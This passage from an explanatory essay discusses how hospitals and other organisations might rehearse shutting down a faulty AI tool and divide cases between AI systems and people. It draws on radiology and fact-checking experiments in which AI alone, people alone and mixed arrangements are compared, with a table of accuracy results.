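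Someone can learn to shut down an AI without knowing the right answer in any particular case. A hospital could decide that staff must stop using its AI tool for reading CT scans if an audit finds more than a certain number of missed bleeds, or if the tool's results change sharply after an update. Staff could rehearse who makes the decision, how to continue without the tool and how to find the patients already affected. If the AI is an agent, they would also have to practise handling half-finished work, such as a claim where the old payment has stopped but the new one hasn't started. This practice will only help if someone measures the signs that are supposed to trigger a shutdown.

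### Giving each case to the AI or to a person

A more radical answer is to give some cases wholly to the AI and others wholly to a person, so that people no longer check most of the AI's work.

The radiologist experiment supports this for people who use AI as those radiologists did. For one common abnormality, cloudy areas in the lung, the researchers calculated which cases should go to the AI, to a radiologist or to a radiologist with the AI, and few belonged in the last group. When the AI was confident that the abnormality was absent, its help improved radiologists' performance, but the AI alone did better still. When it was uncertain, radiologists did better without seeing its estimate. Radiologists also took about 4% longer when they saw the AI's estimates.

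If missing an abnormality is harmful enough, the best division of work between the AI and radiologists involves a radiologist in 51% of cases. This leads to fewer serious mistakes than having a radiologist read every case, and saves about half the cost of the radiologists' time.

Agarwal and colleagues tested a similar division in the fact-checking experiment. The AI, GPT-4o, estimated the probability that each statement was true. It decided alone if its estimate was below about a third or above about two-thirds, and people decided the rest.

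| Who decided | Correct |
|---|---|
| People without AI, every case | 68.9% |
| People with the AI's estimate, every case | 72.3% |
| AI, every case | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without AI | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

When the AI's estimate was 50%, no better than a coin toss, people were still right about 62% of the time. But once the AI had handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its estimate on the rest made almost no difference.

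The researchers calculated that the best possible combination of the AI's estimates and people's answers would have been right 75.3% of the time, only 0.4 percentage points more than the best division of cases. Training these people to combine the two perfectly would therefore have gained very little over dividing the cases well. Training that made them better at fact-checking could have gained more.

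Even the advantage of dividing cases between people and AI may disappear as AI improves. The researchers estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. People would still get a substantial but much smaller share of the cases, and the result would be only negligibly better than letting the AI decide them all. The researchers didn't run a new experiment, so their estimate assumes that people would respond to GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's.

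Dividing cases safely requires accurate estimates of how likely the AI is to be wrong. In the fact-checking experiment, the researchers adjusted the AI's estimates using thousands of statements already known to be true or false. A hospital would have to do this with its own patients, and repeat it when the patients or the scanner changed. Otherwise the AI could assign high probabilities to wrong answers, and nobody would check those cases. Even with accurate estimates, the AI would be wrong in one in ten of the cases to which it gave a 90% probability. The GDPR's limits on full automation would also restrict this approach for some decisions.

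Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues calculate that if radiologists combined the evidence correctly, it would be best for many more patients to have a radiologist working with the AI. They call for research on training that might achieve this. A hospital could test such training by randomly assigning some radiologists to practise combining their estimates with the AI's, with feedback after each case, and comparing their results with those of a well-designed division of cases between radiologists and the AI.

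If dividing the cases between the AI and radiologists did better, the hospital would still need to train people, but for different jobs. Radiologists who received the uncertain cases would need to read difficult X-rays well without help. They would never see the AI's confident mistakes, so practice at catching those would be more useful to the people who audit the cases it decided alone.
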